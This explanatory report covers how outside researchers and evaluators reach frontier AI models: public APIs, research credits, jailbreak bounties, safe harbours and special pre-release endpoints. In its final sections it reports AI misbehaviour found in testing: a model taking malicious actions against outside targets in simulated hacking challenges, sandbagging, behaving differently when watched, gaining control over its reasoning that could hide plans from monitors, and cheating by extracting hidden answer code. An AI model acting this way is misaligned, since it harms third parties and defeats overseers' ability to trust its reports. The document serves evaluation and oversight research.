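# Programmatic access for outside testing and monitoring of AI models: what developers have offered and what a standard would specify

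## How outsiders reach a deployed model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the use of their most capable AI models but keep the models on servers they control. Customers' software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Outsiders who want to know how safe such a model is mostly depend on the same kind of connection. Academic researchers look for biases and for ways around a model's safeguards. Specialist organisations measure whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, ideally before its release. Businesses that have built a model into their own products want to record what it does there, and sometimes to stop it.

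How much outsiders can learn depends on which part of the system their interface reaches. A chatbot has several parts, though it looks like a single thing from outside, and its developers can change one part without changing the rest.

### The parts of a served model

The innermost part is the weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and retrain the model. Developers also save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at particular moments during training.

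A model's weights produce text only when an inference server loads them onto chips and runs the calculations. At each step, the server calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes this serving system in unusual detail. Anthropic was serving its Claude models through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chip. Its servers drew only from the most likely tokens, those whose combined probability reached a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999. A fault in the serving system can change a model's answers even though the weights stay the same. In the worst hour of August 2025, a routing error sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the quality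 of answers fell.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that software places ahead of the user's words. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep its answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from the change, and the API was unaffected. A researcher testing the same models through the API that week could not have detected the drop.

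The safeguards are refusal training, which is part of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute and checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Suspicious exchanges then go to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together rather than separately. Developers can also vary the safeguards around one model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas.

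Outside programs reach a deployed model through an API. Each address on the API is an endpoint, which serves one model in one configuration. A finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, is a program that calls an endpoint and shows the result to a person.

### One request, from keyboard to answer

Suppose a firm sells laboratory staff an assistant built on a developer's API, and a user asks it how to grow a certain bacterium.

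The firm's own software gets the question first. It can log the question, reject it or run it through a filter. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API, which scores text for unsafe content. The software then adds the firm's system prompt, chooses an endpoint and settings, and sends the request. An outsider has the most freedom at this stage, because a researcher with an ordinary API account can skip the product and write the whole request, including the system prompt.

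The request then enters the developer's systems, where outsiders normally see very little. Classifiers screen it, the inference server runs it, and the model often writes out its reasoning, the chain of thought, before it answers. At this point, a developer could let an outsider read the raw chain of thought (unsummarised and unfiltered), the token probabilities, the activations and the classifiers' verdicts. It could also let the outsider fine-tune the weights (train them further on chosen examples) or switch a classifier off. Public endpoints offer only some of this. Anthropic's API can return a summary of the reasoning, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists requests for the model to copy its internal reasoning into the answer among those the company's classifiers decline.

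If a classifier flags the bacterium question, the firm receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio". The refusal can come before any text or partway through the answer. The firm can also have the API retry some refused requests on another model, and the response then identifies the model that answered. Without these labels, a tester could not tell whether a poor answer meant that the model lacked the knowledge, that it held back, or that a weaker model had answered instead. The labels were not always there. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when someone used it to build their own AI, and that Anthropic agreed to make this safeguard visible only after AI researchers had complained.

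OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The system can stop a conversation and alert the customer's own software through a hook, a point where a running system automatically calls outside software to record, inspect or block an event. The review lags behind the agent, so the action that triggered an alert may already be complete.

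### Different jobs, different points of access

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. They want to test the system a real attacker would face, with every safeguard on, and they need to send it large numbers of hostile prompts. To the provider, that traffic looks like an attack. OpenAI tells API customers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly cross a high threshold, and cuts off those that continue, usually after seven days. Red-teamers therefore need permission at least as much as they need deeper technical access. Deeper access still helps, because seeing which layer stopped a prompt tells them what to try next.

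A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, for example whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Safeguards get in the way because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that rate limits on commercial endpoints may keep evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result. The evaluator needs a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, with the classifiers off, and needs it before release, while the result can still change the decision to release.

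Monitoring is ongoing observation of what a model does in real use. A special test version doesn't help with this, because the observer needs to see other people's traffic. A researcher's API account shows only the conversations that the researcher starts. The developer sees all the traffic, a business customer sees the part that passes through its own product, and hardly anyone else sees any of it. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that none shared information about usage trends.

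### Black box, grey box, white box

Software testers have long sorted access by depth, and AI auditors have taken over their vocabulary.

A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. For example, the tester might send the model a thousand questions about chemical weapons and count the harmful answers.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, or limited fine-tuning. The most common example is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. If a model produces a certain dangerous sentence once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester would need about 10,000 samples to expect to see it once. A tester with log-probabilities can supply the sentence, add up the values for its tokens and convert the total to a probability.

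White-box access lets a tester see and change all of a model's internals. The tester can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, and use them to guide a search for prompts that get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a category beyond access to the running model: "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. The paper argues against relying on black-box tests because testers cannot try every possible input. They have to guess which prompts matter, and such guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A black-box tester also cannot examine an input or output filter separately from the model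 it protects. And a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum for an informative audit. Querying the real system gives concrete evidence of its behaviour that documents alone cannot, but leaves gaps that only deeper access can fill.

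Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for testers who can also change the training objective. Charnock and colleagues also classify access to helpful-only models, checkpoints and models with classifiers switched off as black-box, because the tester sees only outputs. This is consistent, but it makes "black-box" a poor guide to how privileged a tester is, since it covers both an evaluator with a helpful-only model weeks before release and a member of the public with an API account. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by both the depth of access and how much the developer tells the evaluator about the model.

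### Who the outsiders are

Independent researchers at universities and non-profits choose their own questions and usually work through public endpoints after release. They have the least protection. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), a study of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protections for third-party research, and some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws.

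Contracted evaluators test models by agreement with the developer, often before release. The best-known are METR and Apollo Research, which specialize in testing advanced models. Most evaluators connect from outside, but OpenAI has begun a pilot with embedded assessors, who work on a developer's premises and within its systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute run similar tests with public money.

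Business customers are also outsiders, but their interest is narrower because they focus on how the model behaves in their own product. Regulators have legal powers. The EU's AI Office, for example, enforces the duties the AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

Harrington and Vermeulen distinguish "second party" work, which the developer authorises and facilitates, from "third party" work, which is fully independent of the developer. This distinction matters for how far to trust a result. Second-party testers have mostly been the ones given deeper access, so the testers who see most also tend to depend on the company whose model they are testing for that access.

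### Access without the weights

For a long time, outside researchers rarely had to arrange access to a model. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI used models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available, so a researcher could download one and study or change it however they liked. Once the leading developers stopped publishing weights, every outside test of their models had to go through a system that the developer had built and could switch off.

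*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and explained the rationale for it. Under structured access, people interact with a model at arm's length instead of receiving a copy, and two kinds of controls apply. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Approved users could build applications on the model, and OpenAI could monitor what they sent and block those who broke its rules.

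A file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool. Shevlane argues that a developer that shares the information therefore shares every use of the tool, with no halfway point at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses only. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer also cannot recall what it has published or stop recipients from passing it on. Access through an interface avoids both problems, because the developer can change the terms of access or withdraw it.

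Shevlane did not want this to make models opaque to researchers. In one scheme, an outside researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the private model and returns only the results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* later built on the general idea and recommended a dedicated "research API".

Shevlane raises the obvious objection that structured access lets the developer decide who may examine its product, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers did have this control. Access programmes were voluntary, and developers could favour research that suited their internal priorities or threatened their business less.

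### Separate offers and no common product

Each company has continued to build its own arrangements, such as Anthropic's refusal categories and OpenAI's risk thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of these principles, the company should get time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. The same month, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body to test advanced models before deployment.

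"Safety API" here means any programmatic interface that a developer offers so that outsiders can test or monitor a model. No agreed product or standard has that name. The closest match in wording is an address on OpenAI's API with "safety" and "alerts" in its path. A customer's software can use it to fetch the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring has raised about that customer's own project, but an independent researcher could not use it to examine anyone else's traffic.

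## Public APIs, research credits and bug-bounty endpoints

Anyone in a country where Anthropic offers its models can open an account, buy credits and start sending requests to Claude straight away. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, researchers don't need to contact the company first.

Plenty of useful research needs only a public API. For a project called Uhura, Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, translated two English test sets into six of those languages. It then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude on the questions through the companies' commercial APIs. This access was enough because the team needed only a model's answers to compare its scores across languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes Uhura among twelve African evaluations whose resources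 it traces.

Usage policies can obstruct research that involves asking a model for prohibited content. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, safety researchers must follow the same usage policy as everyone else, which includes a ban on using the service to harm people. A researcher who gets a warning or loses access can appeal through the help centre. Anthropic's Trust & Safety team acts once an organisation's rate of prompts that break the usage policy passes a threshold, and Anthropic makes no general exception for red-teaming.

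The rate of violating prompts is a sensible way to find attackers among customers, since almost any large customer will send a few. It works badly for safety research. A study of how reliably Claude refuses to help with weapons consists almost entirely of violating prompts, and the researchers could lower the rate only by paying for thousands of irrelevant questions. Other research is unaffected, such as a study of whether Claude answers medical questions worse in Swahili, which would never come near the threshold.

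### Research credits

Both companies give researchers small amounts of free API use. Under the terms Anthropic had posted in May 2026, successful applicants get $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. Their work must address AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to rejected applicants or explain its decisions.

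The credits work only on the standard Claude models, and the programme doesn't include fine-tuning. Anthropic reserves non-public models for a very small number of partners who test before release. The company advises research groups to share one account. This makes budgeting easier, but Anthropic measures violations by organisation, so the whole group could lose access because of one member's jailbreak experiments.

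OpenAI also gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on any of its public models. It wants research on responsible deployment, risk reduction and effects on society, and is particularly interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. But applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, which rules out unaffiliated researchers. Credits don't raise an account's rate limits, so a researcher who needs more requests per minute has to ask separately.

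OpenAI reviews applications for research credits in March, June, September and December and expects to issue the credits four to six weeks after each review. A researcher who just misses one review can therefore wait more than four months, and credits requested to study the newest model could easily arrive after its successor has come out. OpenAI began taking applications to attack GPT-5.5's biology safeguards on April 23, 2026, and had added GPT-5.6 to that programme by July 9, eleven weeks later.

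Other companies offer credits and other support, but these do not amount to permission to probe a closed model. Adan and colleagues compared the terms that providers had published by December 2025. Google's cloud research credits expire at the end of each cycle, and researchers must compete for new ones. Amazon's last 12 months. Microsoft, Oracle and Cohere tie their support to a credit agreement, a project or a grant. Much of this help buys computing time, which is useful to people who run models themselves. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used free Microsoft credits to train and test its own language model on eight specialised chips. Google also has an academic programme for Gemma, its family of models with downloadable weights.

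Adan and colleagues found no programme with long-term access that renews automatically, and no commercial provider that discloses its rules on what grant holders may publish. The lack of a disclosed rule isn't a ban on publishing, but a researcher who will need another grant next year has reason to wonder how the company will react to an embarrassing result.

Anthropic describes one way to get an exemption from its usage policy. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, the company labels the account as exempt. Researchers without such a contact can't use this route.

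### Who gets left out

The provider terms are a small part of the study by Adan and colleagues. They mainly asked who controls the resources behind an evaluation, and whether taking part gives a team any authority over it. They looked for evaluations concerned with Africa between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project from public documents, recording who decided what to test and how to score it, who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access, and whether the team could publish, repeat and continue the work without anyone's approval.

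African teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for the resources to run them achieved at most what the study calls partial independence. IrokoBench, a test of reasoning and knowledge in 17 African languages, used five short-term sources of support, including OpenAI's researcher programme, Google's Gemma programme and a Cohere grant. AfroBench covered 64 languages using credits from Google and OpenAI. None of the five projects that measured capabilities documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary system, so their findings could not affect decisions about release.

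Only two projects scored high on independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition with a foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours of processor time. A group at South African universities analysed the sentiment of tweets on its own hardware and some rented cloud machines. Both teams worked with models they could run themselves, so no developer could cut off their access. Outside testers can't run closed models themselves, even with generous funding.

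The link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as belonging to the team and a provider's credits as revocable by the provider. That seems fair, but a different coding would have weakened the contrast. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics, so the individual cases are more persuasive than the overall pattern.

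Adan and colleagues classified each institute's role in the three joint tests published by the international network of government AI safety institutes. For a July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The scoring software disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili, but they have no documented way to rerun the test.

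Canada's institute, like Kenya's, ran no models in any of the three exercises, so national income doesn't fully explain who ran them. Canada's institute worked on translation, annotation and analysis instead. The documents don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted this arrangement. Adan and colleagues conclude that more access on the same terms won't produce independent evaluators, and ask developers for renewable access lasting several years.

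### Inside a bounty endpoint

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a fault and report it privately. Software companies have long used bounties for security holes. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company that hosts them for many firms. The rules of its security bounty, revised in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, harmful answers and other problems with what a model says. A second programme covers those, and it comes closest to a purpose-built interface for independent red-teamers.

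According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, testers can apply at any time, and Anthropic invites successful applicants through HackerOne. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and open an API account with an email address provided by HackerOne, which presumably helps Anthropic distinguish their tests from real attacks.

Testers then get a free model alias, a special model name to put in their requests. The alias gives them access to Anthropic's latest, most advanced model and the classifiers live on it, and they may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic also shares a confidential set of harmful questions about biology.

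Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the system to answer a wide range of such questions in detail. They can report one at any time. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale and at its own discretion.

Technically this is still black-box access, no deeper than a paying customer's, but the tester has permission to attack the system. The free alias also removes the cost of sending very large numbers of prompts, and because it mirrors the live system, a break found there should matter for real users. Besides collecting reports, one of Anthropic's stated aims is to see whether its own monitoring notices the attacks, so the testers' traffic also tests the people and software watching it.

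The programme wasn't designed to reward testers who break the safeguards on other subjects, or who find that the model gives dangerously bad advice without a jailbreak. Testers also always face the full safeguards, because the alias doesn't give access to a helpful-only model.

Secrecy is the larger drawback. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's express permission they may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers and models, or any jailbreaks, even ones the company has fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. Someone who attacked the classifiers for six months and failed would have valuable evidence of their strength, but could not publish that either.

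Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws differently. Under its security bounty, it says it supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. There is a decent argument for being stricter about jailbreaks. A patch closes a software hole for good, whereas a published jailbreak for biological weapons might work, with small changes, on the next model or a competitor's. That is a reason to withhold the jailbreak itself, but not the number of people who tried, how long they took or how many succeeded.

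Anthropic has released such figures when it chose to. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of an earlier contest, in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model, trying to get it through eight levels of forbidden questions. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two combined several jailbreaks. The result showed that skilled outsiders could beat the defence, though it took many attempts.

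In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. A later round raised the top reward to $25,000 and gave testers early access to new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both rounds let outsiders attack a defence before deployment, when failures are easiest to fix. The current programme mostly tests systems already in use, though Anthropic still holds occasional rounds on classifiers it hopes to deploy.

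People outside the programme can also report universal jailbreaks through a form at Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. But finding one from an ordinary account means sending prompts that count towards suspension.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI used to exclude model behaviour from its bug bounties. In 2024 it told researchers on Bugcrowd, another bounty host, that safety issues were not discrete bugs that engineers could fix directly and often took substantial research to address. It asked people to report them through a separate form and offered no reward.

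The company has since made an exception for biology. In August 2025 OpenAI invited vetted testers to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. It offered $25,000 for the first success, and $10,000 to the first team that managed all ten questions with several prompts. In April 2026 it cut the list to five questions for GPT-5.5. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and made GPT-5.6 the only target from July 28.

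Like Anthropic, OpenAI asks for universal jailbreaks, chooses the testers and requires confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In that round, OpenAI promised the full sum only to the first team to clear all five questions, with smaller awards at its discretion, whereas Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak. If a system has several separate weaknesses, a prize for finding the first one gives other testers less reason to keep looking.

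In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which again excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) lists three categories of problem that qualify. The one that matters most to users covers problems with agents, such as when text an attacker has planted on a web page makes someone's AI agent leak private information. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. The other two categories mainly protect OpenAI. They cover leaks of its proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and ways around its account restrictions and bans. The programme is still a real change from 2024, because OpenAI now pays for reports of some failures of model behaviour that aren't security holes in the usual sense.

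OpenAI's top reward for ordinary software flaws is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that exceptional critical findings can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and up to $172,000 with bonuses.

### Grading a jailbreak

Jailbreaks have had no equivalent of the widely understood severity scores that engineers usually give software flaws. This gap had consequences in 2026, when a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Anthropic's models, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back around the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

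Anthropic then published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and opened a HackerOne channel where security researchers can submit them. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
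- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the first score is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model behaves identically in both cases, so the score measures the danger at a given moment rather than the quality of the safeguard.

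The fourth question gives a technique that is already public the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. That is reasonable as a measure of risk, but it has an awkward side effect. Researchers who publish a jailbreak raise the severity score of their own finding, on a scale that Anthropic hopes governments will use.

### The case for a safe harbour

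A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make that promise voluntarily. They argued that researchers outside the elite fear losing their accounts for breaking the terms of service, as some already had. Some also worry that criticising a company will hurt their chances of a job there. Only people whom the companies choose for their access programmes have explicit permission to test, which narrows both who does the research and what they study.

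The proposal combined a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, with a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Suspensions are quicker and far more common than lawsuits, and can end a project just as effectively. Longpre and his co-authors suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal, so that companies wouldn't have to take every self-described researcher at their word.

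In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress already encouraged bounties and protections for people who look for security flaws, but not for people who study AI safety. In 2025, Stanford HAI concluded that developers' policies often discourage outside evaluation. It is hard to say how much research this has prevented because, unlike suspensions, studies that people decided not to start leave no record.

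*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, borrows from software security and makes three proposals for what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Researchers would file standard reports that identify the system and version, explain how to reproduce the flaw and state which policy or expectation it violates. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

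That last proposal conflicts with the bounties. A tester who beats Anthropic's classifiers and suspects the same technique would work on an OpenAI model can't warn OpenAI without Anthropic's express consent. Unless the companies talk to each other, each learns only about its own vulnerabilities, and nobody learns which ones they have in common.

### Why developers refuse blanket exemptions

Anthropic says it doesn't exempt its credit recipients because the free programme gets thousands of applications a month, and it has to balance support for research against the safety and integrity of its systems. It sends jailbreak researchers to the bounty instead. That is reasonable for someone who wants to break the biology safeguards, but it doesn't help a researcher studying, for example, how models respond to people in a mental health crisis, even though that researcher's prompts may look just as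 alarming.

Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards gives a stronger reason. Professionals conducting an authorised security test break into systems, develop exploits and steal credentials, as criminals do. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority, which a classifier cannot determine from a prompt. The company therefore expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Attackers could also use an exemption open to anyone who claims to be a researcher.

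This is a good argument against letting people exempt themselves, but Longpre and colleagues didn't propose that. If identity is the missing information, someone has to check it, and Longpre and colleagues suggested who might. Anthropic now does some checking itself. It vets security professionals for one of three tiers of access with adjusted safeguards, though its usage policy still applies to them in full. The bug bounties also depend on vetting. The dispute is therefore largely about who does the vetting, and whether researchers can pass it even if the company would rather not help them.

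### What has changed since 2024

The legal half of the proposal has made the most progress. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it commits to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. CyberScoop traced the idea to the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne's text goes beyond security research to cover unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards.

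Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one, for conventional security research, is on by default in every new programme. Opting in doesn't change which systems or problems a company's bounty covers. HackerOne's announcement named no AI developer that had signed up.

HackerOne advises that a company offering a safe harbour should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. Under the safe harbour in Anthropic's security bounty, Anthropic won't take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The safe harbour does not mention suspended accounts. Jailbreaks are out of scope for the bounty, so it offers little reassurance to a researcher who finds one while testing Claude from an ordinary account.

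## Special endpoints for selected evaluators

A few organisations can send requests to models that paying customers cannot reach. They include METR and Apollo Research; SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, a security company; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of them work remotely. The developer gives the evaluator an account and a model name, and the evaluator's own software sends the test questions and scores the answers. A customer's software would work in much the same way, but the evaluator's endpoint is configured differently.

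OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors get public or release-ready models by default. The company provides more access, such as to a helpful-only model, when the evaluation requires it.

### What each kind of access corrects

Access to an early checkpoint lets an evaluator find faults while the developer still has time to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio got access to the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get an order for dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening. With the classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused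 every request and released the model on November 17.

SecureBio would probably have missed the fault if it had tested only the finished product, because every variant with full production safeguards refused the task throughout. An endpoint with the classifiers off keeps an evaluator from mistaking blocks by a separate program for refusals by the model. If an attacker later gets past the classifiers, the model's own refusals are the main remaining safeguard.

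Switching off the classifiers leaves the refusal training in place, so an evaluator can still mistake a refusal for inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. SecureBio adjusts for refusals by leaving refused questions out of the total. If OpenAI does the same, the model answered about 76% of the questions (48.44 divided by 63.46) and refused the other 24%. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 48%, if it got all of those questions wrong, to 72%, if it got them all right.

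The adjusted score assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. The refused questions are probably more dangerous, and may be harder or easier than the rest. A helpful-only model answers everything, so this assumption isn't needed. OpenAI also gave a helpful-only model to a panel of biology experts before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

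A helpful-only model differs slightly from the ordinary version because OpenAI trains it separately. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 on one protein-prediction test, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, but it did better on a test about coronaviruses, 0.45 to 0.42. These gaps may be noise, but they are a reason to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

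The raw chain of thought helps an evaluator work out why a model behaved as it did. A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill, or that it detected the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). A model may also behave well only because it inferred that it was being watched. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied raw chains of thought for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

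UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra depended on this access. The institute put the model in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban cut this to 2 of 500. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. An evaluator who saw only the actions could have taken this for a misunderstanding. The reasoning also gave a reason to doubt the result, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and OpenAI reports that how this affected its behaviour is still unclear.

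Raw reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra did this 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier. A model with that much control might also be able to keep a plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, but Astra's chains of thought were often shorter and left out information a monitor needed.

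Under zero data retention, the developer stores neither prompts nor answers, so an evaluator's questions can't end up in the next model's training data. If a model has trained on the questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The evaluator has to trust that the data is deleted, because the deletion happens on the developer's servers. Zero retention also doesn't suit work where the developer needs a record of the tests. OpenAI, for example, asks outside red-teamers for records of their attacks so that it can reproduce the faults and fix them.

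For GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming companies used a special testing API that reported which stages of the safeguards had blocked a prompt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could also read the chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. This suggests that outsiders might have found more with the same access. However, OpenAI's team also had enormous computing power, and the company does not say whether the jailbreaks its team found met the same criteria.

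Generous access doesn't make up for a test that doesn't suit the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots. Agents, however, need tools and software to run them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sent METR a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex. METR (2026) also had access to the final checkpoint, raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, OpenAI's term for a model without the usual safeguards.

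METR still couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded the affected attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

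### Documented cases and durations

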